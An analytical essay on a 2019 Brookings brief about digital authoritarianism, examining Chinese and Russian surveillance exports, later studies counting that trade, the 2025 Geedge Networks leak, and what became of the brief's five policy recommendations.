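Chinese companies had sold communications equipment abroad for decades. Polyakova and Meserole thought that the products had recently stopped being cheap imitations, and that Beijing had begun to value the sales as a tool of foreign policy and promote them through the Belt and Road Initiative, its infrastructure investment programme. Some of their examples are stronger than others. Ethiopian security services had used equipment from the Chinese company ZTE to monitor opposition activists and journalists, and footage from Ecuador's 4,300 cameras went to the country's intelligence services. For Venezuela, where ZTE was helping to build a national identity card and database, they relied more on what the opposition feared the government would do.

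The brief's best-known numbers are that at least 18 countries used Chinese surveillance systems and at least 36 governments had held Chinese-led trainings on "new media" or "information management". Both come from Shahbaz. "At least" was reasonable because Freedom House had assessed only 65 countries, but some details in the brief differ from Shahbaz's.

In Shahbaz's 18 countries, Chinese firms were combining AI and face recognition to create systems for identifying threats to "public order". One of the countries, Zimbabwe, had signed an agreement for a national face recognition database. Polyakova and Meserole made the stronger claim that the countries "currently use" Chinese systems. A country with a single contract counts the same as one with cameras on every street. The figure measures how widely Chinese companies had found customers, but not how much surveillance those customers carried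 out or whether they would have bought similar equipment elsewhere.

The figure of 36 is looser. The "representatives from" 36 countries who attended trainings held by Chinese officials included journalists and media staff as well as government officials. Shahbaz noted that it was not always clear what happened at the trainings. His best evidence of influence was Vietnam, which sent officials to a training in April 2017 and introduced a cybersecurity law closely resembling China's in 2018. But Vietnam is also a one-party communist state and might have copied the law without the training.

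The political scientist Steven Feldstein, whom Democracy Digest quotes, later found technology linked to Chinese companies in at least 63 countries. IPVM, which specialises in the surveillance industry, objected in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* that he had mixed ordinary video surveillance with the AI kind. The objection is serious because a camera that only records is very different from one that recognises faces. The difference between the earlier count of 18 and Feldstein's 63 may be due more to what each researcher counted than to growth in sales.

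*Understanding and Rolling Back Digital Authoritarianism*, an essay in War on the Rocks, attributes governments' demand for these tools, and how they use them, more to local politics than to Chinese grand strategy. If that is right, a government intent on watching its opponents will look for another seller when it can't buy from China.

### Could Russia's model spread further?

Russia sold less than China, and mostly to its neighbours. Kazakhstan, Belarus and Kyrgyzstan had systems modelled on SORM, and the brief lists telecommunications companies in Iraq, Qatar, Cuba, Mexico and Venezuela among the customers of Protei, a Russian supplier. Polyakova and Meserole still predicted that the Russian model might prove "more adaptable globally" in the long run. Far more countries resemble Russia than China in money and technical skill, and a government can introduce interception and intimidation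 without first building a firewall.

In December Polyakova reported that a popular SORM package from the Russian company MFI Soft cost about $20,000. This is cheap, but it is the price of one product, and a national system needs equipment at every provider and people to use what it collects. She also reported that a Russian programmer had found SORM devices leaking people's locations and telephone numbers.

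Her article contains the best argument against the prediction. She wrote that as more countries adopted Chinese networks, compatible Chinese surveillance equipment would become cheaper and easier to install, and Russian exporters would have fewer opportunities. Russia's own digital infrastructure has since come to depend on supply chains that run largely through China, according to FIIA's *Russia's new digital authoritarianism* (2026).

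The prediction is stronger if it is about laws and methods. A government can copy a requirement to store data, or a rule that providers must install interception equipment, and then buy the equipment from anyone. This kind of influence would not appear in sales figures. However, the evidence in 2019 came mainly from former Soviet republics, which shared institutions and a telephone network with Russia until 1991. Their example is a poor guide to whether a government in Africa or Latin America would do the same.

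### The five recommendations

Polyakova and Meserole made five recommendations to the United States and other democracies:

- **Export controls:** restrict sales to China of the advanced processors and sensors that its surveillance systems use and that only Western companies make.
- **Sanctions:** designate governments as "digital authoritarian" if they routinely use mass surveillance without adequate safeguards, and heavily sanction the companies that supply them, including Western ones.
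- **A democratic model:** develop ways of using digital surveillance for security that also protect civil liberties, and that other countries would prefer.
- **A code of conduct:** bring governments, technology companies and civil society together to agree on procedures against social media manipulation, common terms of use across platforms, and rules for personal data.
- **Public education:** teach people, especially the young, to recognise manipulated information.

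Export controls are the most concrete of these because they target something that China needed and could not yet make. Wilde found in *Can Russia's SORM Weather the Sanctions Storm?* that Russia's SORM also relied heavily on Western technology before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But controls give the target country a reason to develop its own supply, so they may become less effective over time.

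The brief's other recommendations depend most on the democratic model, but it gives almost no detail about what that model would include. A police force that wants cameras needs a product, a price and perhaps a loan. Erol Yayboke and Sam Brannen came closer to offering these in *Promote and Build* (2020), which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, produced with a gift from Facebook. They argued that asking countries to reject Huawei was not enough, and wanted the United States to use development finance to help its own and its allies' companies compete. The brief's proposals for a code of conduct and public education belong to Polyakova's work on disinformation and would do little to help Uighurs at checkpoints.

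Polyakova sounded more hopeful in December, when Munro (2019) interviewed her for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, in the podcast episode *Exporting Digital Authoritarianism, with Alina Polyakova*. She argued that the West should treat the democratic digital domain as an asset to protect, and that it was more resilient than people thought. The Telegram case offers some support for this, even though it happened in Russia. The app was hard to block because so many banks, shops and news sites depended on the same open network that attacking one part of it damaged the rest.

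### Who counts as a digital authoritarian?

Polyakova and Meserole's definition covers the use of digital technology "by authoritarian regimes". It fits several of the customers in their brief badly, since Mexico, Ecuador and Ukraine all held competitive elections. One of the brief's main sources on Russia was a chapter by the researcher Robert Morgus. The book edition of the volume that chapter came from, *Artificial Intelligence, China, Russia, and the Global Order* (Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues, 2019), classes even Russia as a "digital hybrid" between democracy and authoritarianism and reserves "digital authoritarian" for China.

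Democracies use these tools too. Feldstein's index lists 51% of advanced democracies as using AI surveillance, though IPVM's criticism also applies to that number. Shahbaz reported that Italy passed a law in 2017 requiring companies to keep telephone and internet data for up to six years, twice the period Polyakova and Meserole gave for Russia.

Later researchers have mostly widened the term. CSIS applied it to "leaders with authoritarian tendencies", wherever they govern, and considered the adoption of digital authoritarianism inside democracies the most serious long-term threat. Gohdes, Koh and Schumann (2025), in *Digital Authoritarianism*, defined it by its aims of increasing support for those in power, weakening existing opposition and preventing new opposition. The term still has no agreed meaning, and Roberts and Oosterom's systematic review, *Digital authoritarianism*, found that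 much of the literature uses this and similar terms without defining them clearly.

The case for the narrower definition is that the same technology does less harm where courts, journalists and voters can restrain its use. The EU's highest court had already ruled that data retention rules like Italy's were a disproportionate intrusion on privacy, while people in Xinjiang could not expect such a ruling. *Digital Authoritarianism*, a preprint comparing repression across types of government, gives this argument some support. It found that democracies had a greater capacity for digital repression than autocracies but generally held back, except under illiberal leaders, when they behaved much like autocracies. A definition based on the type of regime would miss those cases until the regime had changed.

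Polyakova and Meserole's own recommendation on sanctions contains a better test, which is whether a government routinely carries out mass surveillance without adequate safeguards. This test would separate Italy from Xinjiang without anyone first having to decide whether Ecuador is a democracy. Washington would also have to apply it to its allies and to the American and European companies that sell to them.

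## The project after Polyakova left, and later evidence on the report's claims

Polyakova had left Brookings by February 2020 to run CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on US-European relations. In CEPA's announcement, its chairman praised her for building "two innovative initiatives from scratch". He didn't name them, but presumably meant the Brookings project and her earlier disinformation programme at the Atlantic Council.

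On 5 March Polyakova testified to a Senate subcommittee about the Global Engagement Center. She disclosed that CEPA had been receiving money from one of the center's grants since February 2019, then asked Congress to keep funding the center. She had made the same request while at Brookings, so the grant doesn't explain her position. The main new material since her 2019 testimony was about Africa, where Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries and his troll factory were now working together.

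It is unclear what happened to the project. There is no known announcement that Brookings closed it, merged it or appointed another director. Polyakova's Vail Symposium biography still calls her its founding director after her move, but that would be accurate even if the project had ended.

Meserole stayed at Brookings. According to his curriculum vitae, he became director of research and policy at the AI and Emerging Technology Initiative in 2020 and testified that July at a hearing on China's technological surveillance of religion. He later directed the initiative. In October 2023 he became the first executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an AI safety body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Brookings now lists him as a former expert.

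Brookings also started a Global Forum on Democracy and Technology, whose listed events run from January 2021 to September 2022. Brookings' *Global Forum on Democracy & Technology* describes the forum's central problem as governing technology by liberal values "while outcompeting authoritarian models". This resembles the 2019 brief's call for a democratic model, but the forum also covered inequality and the future of work, and its only connection to Polyakova's project is the shared subject.

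### Demand from buyers and sales from the West

Within six months of the brief's publication, two political scientists writing for War on the Rocks disputed the idea that China was exporting its political system. Feldstein (2020), in *When it Comes to Digital Authoritarianism, China is a Challenge*, quoted the brief's definition as a common one and a sensible start, then divided the subject into six techniques: surveillance, censorship, online manipulation and harassment, cyberattacks, internet shutdowns, and persecution of individual users.

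Feldstein found that China had an outsized influence on only one of these, surveillance. Governments that shut down the internet or jail people for their posts do so without Chinese help. Censorship relies more on local libel and "fake news" laws than on imported equipment. Most sellers of hacking tools are Western. Privacy International, a British campaign group, counted 528 such companies in 2016, over 87% of them in countries that belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

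Even for surveillance, many governments buy from several countries at once. In Saudi Arabia, Huawei was building "safe cities", the British arms company BAE was supplying mass surveillance systems and Japan's NEC was selling face-recognition cameras. Feldstein counted 24 countries in which Chinese firms appeared to be the main supplier. Most were neither full democracies nor full autocracies, eight were in sub-Saharan Africa, and their economies were small. He thought many of them could not have obtained advanced surveillance without China. A good part of the brief's warning therefore still holds, because poor autocracies may depend on Chinese equipment and the loans that come with it, even though rich ones can easily replace a Chinese seller.

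Weiss (2020), in *Understanding and Rolling Back Digital Authoritarianism*, made the more basic objection that when a country buys Chinese cameras and then becomes less free, the purchase may be a symptom of repression rather than its cause. Governments that want to repress people are more likely to buy cameras, and without them they might have repressed people just as much using informers and police files. To show that the technology was responsible, a researcher would have to compare buyers with similar countries that considered buying and declined, which the brief did not do.

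Weiss also doubted that the Chinese trainings counted in the brief had much effect. She cited research by Maria Repnikova, who found that they were designed more to show off China's success than to teach its methods. Polyakova and Meserole had used Ecuador as an example of the technology spreading, but Weiss read the case differently. After a new elected government took office there in 2017, it investigated its predecessor's abuses of the Chinese-built camera system and opened its records to *The New York Times*.

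The best reply to Weiss is that supply and demand affect each other. The Atlantic Council's *China's Surveillance Ecosystem* (2022) accepted that buyers have their own ambitions but argued that Chinese promotion shapes what they adopt. For example, Greitens's *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020) reports that the Philippine government wanted to cut crime by 15% and speed up police responses by 25%. During Xi Jinping's visit in 2018, it agreed to a system of 12,000 cameras from Huawei and a Chinese construction company. China's export-import bank lent 19.11 billion pesos, about 94% of the 20.31 billion cost. The government had its own goals, but without the loan it might have bought a smaller system, a different one or nothing.

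Western companies have also continued to sell surveillance technology. Lillian Nalwoga writes in *Digital Democracy in a Divided Global Landscape* (Feldstein, Basu and colleagues, 2025) that governments in countries such as Ghana, Malawi, Nigeria and Zambia reportedly spend a combined $1 billion a year on digital surveillance, and that the sellers include China, the United States and Britain.

### Three attempts to measure the trade

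The brief's figure of 18 countries came from a Freedom House survey. Three later studies had a wider scope: Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Sheena Greitens's Brookings paper, and *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues.

| Study | What it counted | China | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldstein | Countries with AI surveillance, out of 176, mostly from sources of 2017–2019 | Chinese firms in 63 countries, Huawei alone in 50 | US firms in 32 countries |
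| Greitens | Countries that adopted a Chinese policing platform, 2008–2019 | At least 80 countries | Outside the study |
| Beraja and colleagues | 1,636 export deals for surveillance AI, 2008–2021 | 250 deals | 215 US deals |

Feldstein built his index with one full-time researcher and some volunteers, who searched news reports, company documents and other public sources. He classed each country as either having AI surveillance or not, so one city's face-recognition trial counted as much as a national network. He found some form of AI surveillance in 75 countries. Among the 65 countries that Freedom House had assessed, he found Chinese AI surveillance in 47, compared with 18 a year earlier. Much of the difference probably came from a wider search, though he presented it as growth. It is hard to believe that 29 of those countries first acquired the technology within about a year.

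Greitens excluded cities that had just bought Chinese cameras and counted only "platforms", which combine camera footage, police records and other data in a command centre. Her count was larger than Feldstein's despite this stricter definition. She covered more years, and her team searched specifically for Chinese systems in four languages. Huawei claimed that its safe-city products were in more than 100 countries but refused to give her a list. Greitens thought the true number was between the think tanks' counts and Huawei's. The brief's "at least 18" was far too low.

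She found that countries with high crime rates were more likely to adopt the platforms, as were countries of strategic importance to China, which supports both sides of the argument about motives. She quoted Polyakova and Meserole as an example of an explanation based on Beijing's strategy, and argued that it was incomplete. The people who choose a system are often mayors or provincial governors, who care about crime, tourism and the next election and may know little about national security.

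Greitens found that a country's level of democracy had little to do with whether it adopted a Chinese platform. Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China, which seems to contradict her. They started with the 1,300 sources in Feldstein's bibliography, only 313 of which documented an export deal. They then searched for deals by every company he had named, and by any others in a financial database that listed 2,878 surveillance AI companies.

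The simple averages show how both studies can be right. Autocracies and weak democracies had made an average of 2.2 deals each with Chinese firms, against 1.6 for strong democracies. But strong democracies bought more surveillance AI overall, with 18.2 deals each against 8.5. Beraja and colleagues got a stronger result by comparing surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as robots and genomic equipment, which removes the effect of a country trading a lot with China. They still found a tilt towards less democratic buyers, which they did not find in China's other advanced exports or in American surveillance exports.

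They also found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. Imports did not start rising before the unrest, and mature democracies showed no such pattern. This is good evidence that some governments buy the technology because they fear their own citizens. It also supports Weiss's emphasis on local politics, since the timing of imports depended on unrest in the buying country.

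Democratic institutions tended to weaken in the same years, but that doesn't show that the cameras were the cause, because a government facing protests may buy cameras, arrest opponents and close newspapers at the same time. The count also relies heavily on companies' announcements, and American firms may not announce sales to autocrats. Beraja and colleagues repeated the comparison without the United States and got very similar results. *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI* also appeared at Brookings, but as a working paper of its Center on Regulation and Markets, outside Polyakova's project.

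None of the three studies measured whether the equipment works. Greitens called rigorous evidence on its effects outside China "thin to nonexistent". *Getting Ahead of Digital Repression*, the Stanford Global Digital Policy Incubator's summary of an expert workshop in April 2024, suggests that many governments collect more data than they can use. Even in Xinjiang, staff were reportedly under extreme strain. The Venezuelan identity system that had worried Polyakova and Meserole now links identity numbers to voter rolls and social media accounts, which lets party officials make welfare and medical care conditional on behaviour. But the authorities may store much of the data until they want to target a particular person or neighbourhood. AI could ease the shortage of staff. Workshop participants thought that recent advances had already made censorship less laborious, especially for video.

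### The Geedge Networks leak

In September 2025 a group of hacktivists published 572 gibibytes of internal files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells internet filtering systems. Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall, founded the company in 2018. The research group InterSecLab found contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, and with a fifth government it could not identify. *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* (Cimpanu, 2026) reported in August 2026 that American researchers had found code in Geedge's products that also appears in the Great Firewall.

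Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall* calls the earlier evidence that China exported its model circumstantial or uncertain. That is fair for censorship but too dismissive for surveillance, because the Ecuadorian records were already public. The leak adds proof that foreign governments bought something very like the Great Firewall.

This weakens one of the brief's main predictions. Polyakova and Meserole expected Russia's model to spread more easily than China's because few governments had the money and skill to build a firewall. They didn't foresee that a company would sell one ready-made. Ethiopia and Myanmar are poor countries, and Myanmar's telecom operators reportedly use Geedge equipment to monitor up to 81 million connections at once. Kazakhstan is even stronger evidence against the prediction, because it already had an interception system modelled on Russia's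 SORM and bought Chinese filtering anyway.

The leak also changes the argument about supply and demand. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* points out that Geedge's customers had long records of censorship before they bought anything. The company therefore did not make them authoritarian, but it can send them new features through software updates after testing those features in China. This means Geedge continues to affect what its customers can do after the sale, whereas what happens after the sale of an ordinary camera depends largely on the buyer's politics.

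Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) adds that Geedge's employees in China manage the system remotely, and that data about the customers' internet users reached China, where students at a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had access to it. In 2020 Greitens found no systematic public information on how many safe-city contracts kept customers' data in local hands, though officials in the Philippines and Malta insisted that theirs would.

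In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) extracted 6.9 million working website names from the leaked files and tested them from inside China, Pakistan, Myanmar and Algeria. They found 298,955 blocked names that were missing from the two lists researchers normally use to study censorship.

Sheffey and colleagues explain that many of the leaked names seem to come from monitoring ordinary traffic, and that actual blocklists are rare in the files. In Pakistan, 1.6% of the leaked names were blocked, slightly less than the 1.9% for a standard list of the million most popular sites. The test also can't show whose equipment did the blocking. The test is better evidence of how much censorship researchers had been missing than of what Geedge blocks for its customers.

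Pakistan's firewall also shows that a buyer can change suppliers. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) reports that the first version used technology from Sandvine, a Canadian company. After Sandvine pulled out in 2023, Geedge supplied a new version that included components from Niagara Networks, an American firm, and Thales, a French one. A separate phone-interception system came from Germany's Utimaco. The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says* reports that Niagara told Reuters it follows American export rules and doesn't know who the end users are. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China exports censorship tech to authoritarian regimes* (2025) reports that Thales denied any part in the surveillance function. Polyakova and Meserole had wanted sanctions to cover Western suppliers too, and this case supports their position. It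 also shows the limit of acting against one company, since Pakistan was able to replace Sandvine.

Within China, the Great Firewall has become harder to evade. ChinaFile's *Leaked Documents Show the Success of China’s VPN Crackdown* (2026) describes how VPNs, once fairly easy for ordinary users to get, have become much less accessible. The work behind the crackdown may also benefit Geedge's customers, because the leaked files include lists of VPN servers and software for finding more.

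### Russian internet control since 2019

The brief's contrast between Chinese filtering and Russia's main reliance on interception and intimidation did not last. The equipment required by the sovereign internet law let Roskomnadzor interfere with a single service, and in March 2021 the agency used it to slow down Twitter. At first the filter acted on any address containing "t.co", Twitter's link shortener, so it also slowed unrelated sites such as microsoft.com. Still, this was far more precise than the attempt to block Telegram three years earlier.

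After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. In August 2025 it restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, and from September new phones sold in the country had to come with Max, a state-backed messaging app. In February 2026 the Kremlin confirmed that it had blocked WhatsApp. The authorities also cut mobile internet in many regions during 2025, usually citing the danger of Ukrainian drones.

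Max follows the approach the brief described in Xinjiang, where blocking other platforms pushed people onto WeChat, whose messages officials could read. Polyakova and Meserole were right that Russia lacked China's means in 2019, but they underestimated how far it would move towards Chinese methods.

Their doubts about a fully isolated Russian internet are harder to judge, because Russia has found less disruptive ways to get much of the same control. It can block the services it dislikes, promote one it can supervise, and shut down mobile data in a single region for a few days. Each of these still does some damage. A mobile shutdown, for example, also disrupts card payments and taxi apps. But the government can choose when and where to accept that damage, which it couldn't do if it cut off the whole country.

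### What became of the recommendations

The United States adopted part of the brief's first recommendation, on export controls. In October 2019, about two months after publication, it put the Chinese camera makers Hikvision and Dahua on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell to listed companies. Greitens points out that the official notice cited their role in repression and "high-technology surveillance" in Xinjiang. No known document connects the decision to the brief.

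In October 2022 the US government imposed much broader controls on advanced chips. These would have satisfied Polyakova and Meserole's request for limits on processors, although the government justified them mainly by citing China's military use of AI. In December 2025 President Trump partly reversed course by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

The United States has not adopted the "digital authoritarian" label for governments, but it has punished individual suppliers, including Western ones. It put Sandvine on the Entity List in February 2024 and removed it that October, after the company promised to leave dozens of undemocratic countries. This was close to the sanctions recommended in the brief, and it changed the company's behaviour, although Sandvine had already left Pakistan by then.

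The European Union made the most progress on a code of conduct. In 2025 it brought its voluntary code on disinformation, which Polyakova and Fried had found vague, under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The United States scaled back its work against disinformation when Congress let the Global Engagement Center's mandate expire in December 2024.

The democratic model, on which much of the brief depended, has done worst. President Biden's "digital solidarity" strategy of 2024 came closest to it by trying to unite countries around technology that respects rights. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the United States intended to keep its lead in AI and would resist other countries' efforts to regulate American technology. Feldstein and colleagues describe the new approach as transactional, rewarding governments that make concessions to Washington.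 In the same collection, Arindrajit Basu argues that this is a mistake even for a government concerned mainly with competing against China, because developing countries need a reason to prefer the American offer.

Greitens had given similar advice in 2020, suggesting that Washington talk less about China and more about what it could offer instead. She also warned that Chinese companies were getting ahead in writing the technical rules. She cited a *Financial Times* report that these companies had made the only proposals for surveillance standards at the UN's telecommunications agency since 2016, and that the agency had approved half of them.
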